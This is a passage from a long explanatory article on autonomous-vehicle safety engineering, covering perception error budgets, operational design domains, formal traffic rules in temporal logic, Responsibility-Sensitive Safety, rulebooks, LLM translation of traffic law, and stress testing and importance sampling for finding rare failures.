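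where "12 choose i" is the number of ways to pick which i images the model misses. With p = 0.1, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, which is well within the limit. With p = 0.124, it reaches two in 10,000. Pai therefore requires the model to miss the sign in no more than 10 per cent of images. A model that is wrong one time in ten can be good enough because the system doesn't rely on any single image.

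Pai also calculates how much test data would support that figure. To have at most a probability δ that the measured error rate is off by more than ε, a tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, which requires 26,393.

The assumption of independence matters because the 12 images show the same sign within a few seconds. Suppose that low sun hides the sign in every image on one approach in 100, and that the model misses 9 per cent of images on the other 99. The model's overall miss rate is 9.9 per cent, which meets the requirement, but the system fails on at least one approach in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

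Requiring robustness under each named condition would expose this problem. Shahbeigi and colleagues attach each performance requirement to a row of a coverage grid. In their example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing under that row's conditions. If the sign detector had to meet its 10 per cent limit separately in low sun, it would fail immediately, but this remedy works only for conditions that have their own row.

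### What the data must contain

The third stage of AMLAS turns the requirements into a specification for the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also treats the data as part of the safety work. Heyn and colleagues point out that without a written specification, the choice of training set often limits a model to conditions that nobody has stated.

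For the Mill Lane shuttle, a data specification might require 500 pictures of children in each combination of light and rain that the ODD permits. If one combination accounts for 1 per cent of the pictures the shuttle collects, the developer will need about 50,000 pictures to fill that quota by chance. Writing down the quota in advance shows the developer which combinations it will need to seek out or stage.

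The developer also needs a labelling specification, which tells the people marking the pictures, for example, how much of a child must be visible for the child to be labelled, and whether a crossing guard's paddle gets the label "stop sign" or its own label. If the paddle and ordinary stop signs share a label, a model trained on the labels alone gets no direct information about the difference, however many examples the developer collects.

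### What engineers said in 2022

Before ISO 34503 appeared, engineers had trouble agreeing on what an ODD was. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people for about an hour each for a 2022 study. Seven worked for two parts suppliers, four for three carmakers, one for a research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. Four of the interviewees later joined a focus group, and the researchers reported the themes that a majority of that group supported.

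All 13 interviewees accepted the SAE definition of an operational design domain (ODD), but all said that ODDs lacked a standard format, and most considered the definition incomplete. Ten wanted it to mention road and lane conditions explicitly. One interviewee described starting with use cases (descriptions of what the system should do) and deriving the ODD from them, while another started with an ODD and derived the use cases from it. Interviewees also said that phrases like "good weather conditions" had no clear meaning, that colleagues failed to record assumptions as assumptions, and that the developers who wrote the functions had too little say in defining the conditions.

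The sample was small and drawn mainly from one supplier, so the study can't show how common these problems were across the industry. ISO 34503 has since addressed part of the complaint, for example by replacing "light rain" with a number. Interviewees also complained that nobody had a method for showing that an ODD was complete, which the standard has not resolved.

### Deriving the conditions from data

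The flight envelope is a simple example of an operational design domain (ODD) written by experts. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes it as the combinations of altitude and speed in which an aircraft type must operate properly. Experts find such boundaries hard to write down when many variables interact, so one response is to work out the ODD from data recorded during operation.

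Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point, with a score of 1 at the point that falls towards 0 with distance. Write αᵢ(x) for the score that recorded point i gives to a new condition x. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two nearby points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give scores near zero, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using recorded conditions held back for that purpose.

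They tested the method on experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. Experts had already defined the correct ODD for these systems, so the researchers could check the method's decisions on a million new conditions against it. More than 99 per cent of the conditions the method accepted were inside the ODD. But at the chosen thresholds it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid conditions for vertical manoeuvres and 46 per cent for horizontal ones, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of the ODD.

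The method was much better at leaving out gaps in the data than a convex hull, the shape of a tight skin stretched around all the points. In one test, the researchers excluded a region from the vertical ODD. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the test conditions in that region, while their method accepted 4 per cent, and 0.6 per cent once they supplied examples of conditions to exclude.

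Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes safe ones that don't. This is a serious limitation for rare cases, because the missing conditions are the ones developers need to find. The method also needs conditions in numerical form, which suits altitude and speed, but it is hard to see what number would represent who is holding a stop sign. The method is more useful as a warning that a system has met conditions outside its recorded data, and Christensen and colleagues present it as a supplement to expert knowledge.

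### Does an ODD say how to behave?

An ODD specifies where a system works but not what it should do there, and the standards largely accept this limit. ISO treats the ODD and the scenario as separate descriptions, and only a scenario may define the vehicle's desired behaviour. Scholtes and colleagues deliberately exclude goals, values, norms and expected behaviour from their six layers, which describe only what an observer could see. An ODD that included streets with school buses would have been the same before and after the software release that made Waymo's cars drive past the buses.

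The division between conditions and behaviour is not strict. ISO's example ODD, which allows a car to drive at 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain, includes a rule about behaviour. A developer can also avoid specifying some behaviour by excluding the conditions that call for it. If the Mill Lane shuttle stays in its depot from 3 to 3.30 p.m., nobody has to specify how it should pass 200 children, but that is when people on the street need it most.

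For the conditions that remain, developers need a separate specification of behaviour. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds rules for inferring from a scene which manoeuvres are available to the car. On Mill Lane, such a rule could connect "a crossing guard is holding out a paddle" with "wait". The approach suits development best, when engineers define the scene and every fact in it is certain. In traffic, the car's system may assign only a 70 per cent probability to the guard holding out the paddle, and a second rule may require the car to clear the road for a bus behind it.

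## Can rules of conduct be written formally and ranked?

On Mill Lane, the rule to wait for a crossing guard can conflict with the rule to clear the road for a bus. A developer can rank the two rules and write them in a form that software can check. Developers mostly use three methods to do this. Temporal logic expresses traffic law as formulas, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) calculates how much room a car must leave, and rulebooks rank rules that a car cannot follow all at once. These methods work well for the situations they describe, but somebody still has to choose numbers and priorities that the law does not supply.

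### Translating a stop sign into logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what is true at different times. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used it for German motorway rules. They collected each rule from statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, and restated it precisely in ordinary language, which lawyers can review without reading any logic. They then defined the facts that software would have to check and combined them into a formula.

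Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did the same for junctions. Under German law, a driver at a stop sign must stop and give way. The researchers handle giving way in separate rules, so their stop-sign rule requires only that the car stand still in front of the stop line for a minimum time before it enters the junction. To check that, software needs three definitions:

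- "Line ahead" means that the stop line is in front of the car and less than 1 metre away.
- "Standing still" means that the car's speed is at most 0.1 metres per second.
- "Crossing" means that the line is ahead now but not at the next instant.

The last step joins these facts with logical operators.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬A | A is false |
| A ∧ B | A and B are both true |
| A ⇒ B | If A is true, B must be true |
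| X(A) | A is true at the next instant |
| G(A) | A is true from now on; G[0,3](A) covers only the next three seconds |
| F(A) | A is true at some later instant |
| O(A) | A was true at least once before |

"Crossing" is therefore "line ahead ∧ X(¬line ahead)", and the whole rule is

G( crossing ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light ⇒ O( G[0,3]( line ahead ∧ standing still ) ) ).

The innermost part is true at any instant from which the car stands at the line for three seconds. The O requires such an instant to have occurred before the car crosses, and the outer G applies this requirement throughout the drive. Linear temporal logic, an older notation, can order events but cannot express "for three seconds". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) used it for dual carriageways. The junction rules need metric temporal logic, which adds durations.

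Maierhofer and colleagues also assume that each scenario contains a single junction. Without this assumption, a proper stop at one junction would excuse the car from stopping at the next, because the O operator has no time limit. They suggest updating the scenario as the car drives.

The F operator causes a different difficulty because it refers to future events. One of the motorway rules forbids a car from moving into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead on the slip road will later join the motorway. Software checking a recording can look ahead to see whether the vehicle joined, but a moving car has to predict whether it will.

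### Numbers the law leaves out

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) note in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that traffic rules rarely have the detail an engineer would expect. Their formal rule for stop signs requires a three-second wait, which the German regulation does not mention. A car that waits 2.9 seconds breaks the formal rule, and so does one that waits ten seconds but stops 1.2 metres short of the line. Formalising the motorway rules required many more such choices.

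| Idea in the rule | Value the researchers chose |
|---|---|
| Only slightly faster than another vehicle | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Braking abruptly | Losing more than 2 metres per second every second |
| Slow enough to impede traffic | At least 54 km/h below the permitted or recommended speed |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead at 10 km/h or less |

Exact limits can produce odd results. The motorway rules forbid a car from driving faster than the traffic on its left unless that traffic is in a queue, which the researchers define as at least three vehicles ahead travelling at 60 km/h or less. If the left lane is moving at 60 km/h, a car on the right may pass it at just under 80 km/h. If the left lane speeds up to 61 km/h, the exception ends and the car on the right has to slow to 61 km/h.

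Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is vague because courts have to judge cases with incomplete evidence, whereas an automated car records the scene and can apply exact rules. That explains some of the vagueness, but words like "abruptly" also let courts consider circumstances that nobody foresaw, which they can't do if the rule is a fixed number.

The researchers checked their motorway rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each lasting a few seconds. About 63 per cent of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limit, and 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. Either most of the drivers broke the law in that short time, or the formulas are stricter than the law is in practice.

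High scores can also mislead, because an "if … then" formula counts as satisfied whenever its condition never arises. About 90 per cent of vehicles in the junction recordings satisfied the stop-sign rule, but most vehicles never passed a stop sign. The remaining 10 per cent or so that broke the rule therefore made up more than about 20 per cent of those that passed a sign. Many of these rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just beyond it.

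### How much room is enough?

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye started from the legal duty of care instead of the traffic code. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, provided that other road users behave within reasonable limits. It does not guarantee that the car will never crash, because a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop others from driving into it.

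The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out the worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. Write v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ for the response time, a for the rear car's acceleration, and b_r and b_f for the braking of the rear and front cars. The minimum safe distance is

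d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, so it covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to about 24 metres.

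The formula cannot determine which figure is right. Braking at 6 m/s² is possible on a dry road but not on packed snow, and hard braking is unpleasant for passengers. The choice also affects other road users, because a lane of 4.5-metre cars carries about 1,500 cars an hour at the longer distance and 2,500 at the shorter one. Choosing the parameters therefore requires judgement about context, and the car still has to recognise when a wet or icy road calls for different values.

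The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. At 10 m/s², it would stop in 20 metres instead of 25, and a car following at exactly the minimum distance could hit it. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk but require a gap of 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject such extreme caution because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to set the assumed values.

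The safe distance depends heavily on the values chosen. Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rules use a similar formula without the acceleration term, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front one. At 20 metres per second, their safe distance is 7 metres.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake. It doesn't set their values, so two developers could follow it and still choose very different safety distances.

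When the gap becomes too short, the rear car has to brake at the agreed minimum rate once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again. The proof shows that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for driving along a lane.

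### Ranking rules that conflict

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method the driverless-car company nuTonomy used to handle conflicting rules. Each rule assigns a possible course of events, x, a violation score r(x), which is zero if x follows the rule. A score for speeding might multiply the time spent above the limit by the excess speed, so that a car that has to break the limit does so as little as possible.

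The developer then ranks the rules in a partial order, which means that some pairs of rules can stay unranked. One course of events, x, is at least as good as another, y, if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), a higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, x can do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose a double-parked van blocks most of a lane beside a solid centre line, and the oncoming lane is empty. The car should leave 1 metre of clearance in case someone opens a door. It has three options.

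| Option | Collision | Blocked | Missing clearance | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 |
| Cross the solid line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 m |

The developer ranks avoiding collisions first and avoiding being blocked second, with the clearance and line rules below both. Waiting then ranks below the other two options. If the developer has not ranked clearance against the line, neither squeezing past nor crossing the line is better, and the rulebook leaves the choice to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. The car crosses the line if clearance ranks higher, and squeezes past if the line rule does. Censi and colleagues found that their planner changed its path in the same way when overtaking a stationary vehicle.

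If a cyclist were oncoming, crossing the line would have a high collision score and the car would reject that option. If the developer instead ranked the clearance and solid-line rules above the rule against being blocked, the car would wait until the van left.

A strict ranking that puts clearance first would make the car drive 20 metres over a solid line to gain a single centimetre of clearance. The developer can instead give rules the same rank and combine their scores using weights, but then somebody has to decide how many metres over the line to accept for each centimetre of clearance.

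The same method would settle Waymo's school-bus conflict. If "stay stopped for the bus" ranks above "do not impede", the car stays stopped even when it predicts that it is in the way. Without a ranking, either staying stopped or driving on is acceptable, and with weights, a strong enough prediction that the car was in the way could outweigh the bus's signals. But even with the ranking, driving on does not count as a violation if the car mistakenly treats the signals as off, as it did after a remote assistant answered "No". Allowing the car to follow a police officer who waves traffic past the bus would require another rule, ranked above both.

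### Who chooses the ranking?

In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car cannot stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down before the impact. If the rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed.

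An engineer who ranks fault first accepts a harder crash to avoid blame. Censi and colleagues argue that countries should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate, rather than leave these choices to engineers.

The number of rules is another problem. NuTonomy used about 15 in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Ranking 200 rules individually could mean comparing 19,900 pairs. They propose sorting the rules into a dozen ranked groups, which makes the work manageable, but someone still has to decide where each new rule belongs.

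Three kinds of change provably preserve all the preferences a rulebook already expresses: ranking a pair of rules that was unranked, combining rules that share a rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A rule that developers write after a dangerous edge case will usually belong near the top, where it can override existing preferences. The proof does not cover that change, so developers have to recheck how the car behaves.

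### Can language models translate the law?

Experts take a long time to write formulas by hand and have to revise them when the law changes. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, could do some of this work. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn rules from German law and an international road-traffic treaty into metric temporal logic, with people reviewing its output.

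In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tried to do without the human reviewer. They took 20 rules about the solid white line from German court decisions and had GPT-4.1 translate them into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. They prompted the model to identify who may do what and when, describe the road scene implicit in the rule, write the code, and explain it. For a ban on overtaking in the oncoming lane, the scene description adds that the line separates two directions of traffic, a fact missing from the rule itself.

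With this prompt, the model translated 75 per cent of the rules correctly. It got 60 per cent right when the researchers gave it 19 worked examples instead, and 55 per cent when they also rewrote the rules in simplified English. Describing the scene may well help, but the difference between 75 and 60 per cent is only three rules. If the 20 rules were a random sample, the true success rate of the best method could be from about 51 to 91 per cent. All 20 rules also concern one road marking. Even at 75 per cent, a car would misapply one rule in four every time that rule came up.

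A correct translation of a rule is useless if the car applies it in the wrong situation. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model identify the driving situations to which each of 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law applied. Without extra training, the model found 96 per cent of the correct situations, but only 19 per cent of the situations it named were correct. For example, it often matched any provision that mentioned traffic lights to junctions. The researchers then trained it to recognise each of 227 features of a traffic scene separately. After this training, it still found 95 per cent of the correct situations, and 76 per cent of those it named were correct.

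They also used the method to derive instructions for 896 combinations of road features. They report that it improved accuracy by 37 per cent for things a car must do and 38 per cent for things it must not do, measured by comparing the wording with instructions that people had written. One of their three measures counts shared words and would give "must stop" and "must not stop" a similarity of 0.8 out of 1. The gains show that the wording came closer to the human versions, but they are weaker evidence that a car following the instructions would drive legally. Jian and colleagues have also tested a compliance monitor on a moving vehicle.

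### Exceptions, customs and mistaken perception

One objection to formal rules is that the existing ones leave out a lot. The junction rules of Maierhofer and colleagues omit signals from police officers, pedestrians, cyclists and buses, and assume that the car has a clear view. They also attach each stop sign to a section of road, so they cannot represent a stop paddle held by a crossing guard. More rules would fill some of these gaps but could also create new conflicts. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running formal rules together to find such conflicts before a car encounters them. This could reveal two incompatible rules about buses, but only if both had already been written.

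Local custom is harder to formalise. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS separates assertive driving from aggressive driving, a distinction that depends on what a particular society accepts. A gap that seems considerate in one city may lead other drivers to cut in elsewhere. Rulebooks can accommodate some of this variation, because a developer can learn the preferred clearance from local drivers and keep fixed safety rules ranked above it. Customs that break the law, such as the Pittsburgh left, are more difficult because a developer can hardly write them into a car's rules, but the car still has to expect them from other people.

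The most serious objection is that every rule relies on what the car perceives. As in the perception-contract example, an overestimated gap can pass the distance test when the true gap is too short. If the car misses the vehicle ahead, it has no distance to check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this and want at least two independent systems to detect each object, but a snowstorm could make both fail at once.

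### Limits on a learned driver

Supporters of formal rules can reply that engineers need to formalise only what a learned planner must never do, and can leave the many decisions that nobody can write down to the planner. The planner can propose a path, and a separate program can reject it if it breaks a rule, then choose another path or brake. RSS suits this arrangement because it applies to any planner, however it was built.

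Engineers have good reason to want such a check for learned planners. According to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), these planners pick up shortcuts such as copying the driver's previous action. The strongest recent planners on nuPlan, a driving benchmark, combine learning with rules that select or refine the path. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar idea to a language model's decisions, using reachability analysis to calculate where vehicles could be in the next few seconds.

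The nuPlan results are encouraging for planning but provide little evidence about perception, because the benchmark gives these planners the true positions of everything around them. Suppose a learned planner proposes 100 dangerous paths, 60 because of poor planning and 40 because the car failed to detect someone. A perfect rule check that uses the same perception system would stop the 60 but pass the other 40. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) warns that filtering a learned planner's proposed paths can also fail in conditions unlike the training data, where violations are harder to detect.

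Braking can also be unsafe. Jian and colleagues cite a report of a Waymo taxi that stopped illegally and held up emergency crews. So a program that rejects every path still needs a ranking to choose the least bad one.

The limits also prevent only the harms somebody has written into them. A car could creep past a stopped school bus without breaking the safe-distance rule, because no vehicle is in front of it. The rule would also let it drive away from a construction worker's stop sign if the road immediately ahead was clear.

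## How are rare cases found before deployment?

Developers also need to find harms that no rule covers yet. They search fleet recordings for odd events, work through scenarios systematically, steer simulators towards crashes, and generate artificial scenes with learned models. These methods can find failures far sooner than ordinary driving would. They are less reliable for estimating how often those failures will happen on real roads, and none can find a situation that its recordings, simulator or generator cannot represent.

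### Searching the fleet's recordings

A large vehicle fleet records far more than people can watch. The simplest filter is a trigger, a rule that saves a recording when a specific event occurs, such as hard braking or a safety driver taking over. Triggers are easy to run, but they catch only cases that produce a symptom engineers chose to look for.

In active learning, software ranks new pictures by how uncertain the model's output is, and people label the most uncertain ones first. This can find a cyclist half hidden by rain, but it misses confident mistakes. If a detector classifies a person in a yellow raincoat as background with high confidence, the picture ranks low and nobody looks at it.

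Engineers can also search recordings by typing a description, such as "person holding a stop sign", and software returns matching clips. In 2022, Intel said that its subsidiary Mobileye could search 200 petabytes of recordings this way and get thousands of results within seconds.

When an event is rare, even a good search returns mostly wrong clips. Suppose 100 clips out of ten million show a person holding a stop sign. A search that finds 90 per cent of them, and wrongly returns 0.1 per cent of the rest, produces 90 correct clips and about 10,000 wrong ones. The search is still useful, because people can check 10,000 clips but not ten million.

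Somebody would otherwise have to think of the description first, so Mobileye built a tool called Meteor to automate that step. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, a model that handles images and text describes each clip in about 120 words and scores it on qualities such as visibility and rarity. When the driving model fails on a recording, Meteor proposes a cause in words, retrieves other clips that match it, and tests the driving model on them. If the errors on those clips are much worse than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends the clips for training.

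Their reason for grouping failures is that ordinary training minimises the average error, which hardly changes if a model always misses a fallen motorcyclist who appears in one recording in a million. Meteor's goal is instead

min over θ of [ max over s of ( average loss on G(s) ) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, s for a named scenario, G(s) for a collection of variations on it, and loss for the size of the model's error. Training then concentrates on the worst scenario, however rare it is. Averaging within each scenario stops a single mislabelled picture from dominating.

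Meteor deliberately excludes "black swan" events, which Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. Excluding them makes sense for training, because one example can't confirm a pattern. But if the tail consists of 100,000 kinds of hazard that each appear once, most of them will look like black swans. Mobileye's accounts of Meteor include no measured results.

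### Working through scenarios systematically

Experts can look for dangerous situations that no car has recorded. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on ways to do this. It distinguishes triggering conditions from safety-critical situations. Glare that hides the car ahead is a triggering condition, but if it lasts for only one video frame, the software that tracks objects over time will probably fill the gap. A short following distance is a safety-critical situation, though it may do no harm while the camera is working. A search for only one of these can miss crashes that require both.

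An expert usually starts by describing a scenario in words, such as "a car cuts in". Engineers then choose the quantities that vary, such as the gap and the speeds, give each a range, and pick values for individual tests. Zhang and colleagues list coverage, practicality and the explosion in the number of scenarios as open problems.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, address coverage with a test inspired by the human driving licence. They describe each cut-in by the gap between the two cars and their difference in speed when the other car starts to change lanes, then calculate how hard the tested car must brake. They skip cases that need almost no response and cases where no car could avoid the crash. They test the riskiest of the remaining cases most densely.

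*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a test of 36 cases, each run three times, with ranges set from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A car that never collides in these runs earns a certificate at 95 per cent confidence.

That confidence depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Without it, 36 randomly chosen cases with no failure would show only that the car fails in fewer than about 8 per cent of cases. The assumption is reasonable for braking, which depends smoothly on distance and speed. It is weaker for learned perception, whose output can change completely between two video frames that look the same to a person. Similarity here is also measured only by gap and speed, so the certificate does not cover differences such as low sun or the colour of the other car.

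Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which passed the tests for six of the 14 skills. It collided with a pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing in 79 per cent of cases, and with an oncoming vehicle drifting into its lane in 71 per cent. These are ordinary situations, and Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes followed no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour. They conclude that testing should not concentrate on rare cases.

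The conclusion is sound, but the percentage does not show that unusual situations are safe. If they made up 1 per cent of miles driven and 10 per cent of crashes, each mile in them would be 11 times as dangerous as an ordinary mile. A situation that looks ordinary to a crash investigator may still be poorly represented in the training data.

### Finding the likeliest way to fail

A simulator can produce a crash in almost any test. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No system could avoid that crash, so engineers learn little from it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely route to a failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

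maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E.

Each s is the situation at one moment, each a is a disturbance such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of speed, and E is the set of failures. The goal is to find the most probable sequence that ends in a failure.

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian if she speeds up slightly at three moments in a row. If each change independently has a probability of one in ten, the sequence has a probability of one in 1,000. The car would also hit her if its camera went blank, which has a probability of one in 100,000. A search for failures should return the first failure, because it is 100 times more likely and probably more useful to fix.

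Most versions use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each and gradually favours those that score well. Here the program controls the disturbances, and it loses points for improbable ones and for runs that end without a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box, which only has to return how likely each step was and whether a failure occurred. The method therefore works on learned models whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

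Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps pilots avoid other aircraft, in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft. They gave the most likely near-collisions to the ACAS X developers. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not.

That kind of comparison suits software updates. Comparing Waymo's August 2025 release with the previous version might have shown that only the new one drove on past a stopped school bus. But the simulator would have needed to include buses letting children off, and the testers would have had to count an illegal pass as a failure, because a search for collisions alone could have missed the problem.

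Later work improved the search for failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), reinforcement learning with neural networks was more efficient than the earlier tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) guides the search towards situations that experts consider critical.

The search cannot prove that a system has no failures, and it does not measure how often the system fails. For example, the most likely failure sequence might have a probability of one in a million, while 10,000 less likely ones each have a probability of one in 100 million. Together, those 10,000 would be 100 times as likely as the one the search returned.

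### Measuring a failure rate with fewer runs

Testers can measure a failure rate by running the simulator with events at their natural frequencies. If the car fails in one run in a million, 100 million runs will produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10 per cent.

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. Write P(x) for the natural probability of a run x, and q(x) for its probability in the altered simulator. After n runs,

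failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x)/q(x).

F is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight, W, divides the count of each failure by the factor by which the simulator increased its frequency.

Suppose a car fails whenever another driver cuts in and then brakes hard, and at no other time. On real roads, one run in 1,000 includes the cut-in, and one cut-in in 1,000 leads to hard braking, so the car fails in one run in a million. The altered simulator makes the driver cut in on one run in two and brake hard after one cut-in in five. The car now fails in one run in ten, and each failure has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001.

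In 900 runs the car fails about 90 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001, so the weights add up to 0.0009, and dividing by 900 gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. The number of failures varies by about nine, so the error is 10 per cent, the same as for 100 million ordinary runs.

Reducing the number of runs this way depends on knowing which events to make more common. Suppose the car also fails once in a million runs when a lorry sheds its load, and the testers didn't make that event more common. Their 900 runs will almost certainly include no shed load, so they will report a failure rate of one in a million, apparently accurate to 10 per cent, when the true rate is two in a million.

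In the rare series where a load does fall, the run in which it falls can have a far larger weight and push the estimate to roughly 1,000 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over every series the testers might have run, but this is little help to testers who run only one.

The same correction applies to tests on real roads. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 lets developers choose test routes for their difficulty, and suggests using importance sampling to quantify the benefit of doing so. If a type of junction makes up 1 per cent of ordinary driving and 20 per cent of test driving, each failure there should count as one twentieth of a failure when estimating the failure rate in ordinary driving.

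Long drives are also a problem because they involve many random choices, and a run's weight is the product of one ratio for each choice. Suppose each ratio averages 1 and has a variance of 0.1. The variance of the product is 1.6 after ten choices and about 13,800 after 100, so a few enormous weights determine the result. According to Liu and Feng, this growth is why most importance-sampling tests cover only short scenes with few road users.

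### Training the traffic to be dangerous

In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a method in *Nature* called dense reinforcement learning, which trains simulated traffic to create dangerous situations. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how they removed the long stretches of driving in which everyone behaves as expected. They trained the neural networks that control the surrounding vehicles only on moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. This approach follows from Liu and Feng's theorem that ordinary examples mostly add noise.

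In the tests, a real car drove through simulated traffic on an urban track in Ann Arbor and a motorway track in Ypsilanti. The article's headline reports a saving of a factor of 1,000, but its text reports 99.99 per cent fewer test miles, which is a factor of 10,000 and would reduce 100 million miles of testing to 10,000. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from 1,000 to 100,000.

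The group's current simulator limits how much the weights vary by changing the behavior of one nearby vehicle at a time, and only when a crash is possible. All other behavior stays natural, so its ratio is 1. In the earlier example, altering only three of the 100 choices would reduce the variance from 13,800 to 0.33.

Critical moments are hard to identify. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that existing predictors either raise too many false alarms or overlook real dangers. It proposes training a predictor in stages, with a higher share of critical events at each stage. The 2026 simulator estimates the chance of a crash using a model of human driving in place of the car being tested, so it should be good at exposing the car to situations that people find dangerous. But nothing in that estimate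 would lead the simulator to emphasize the many edge cases that are dangerous only for the machine, such as a person in yellow clothing.

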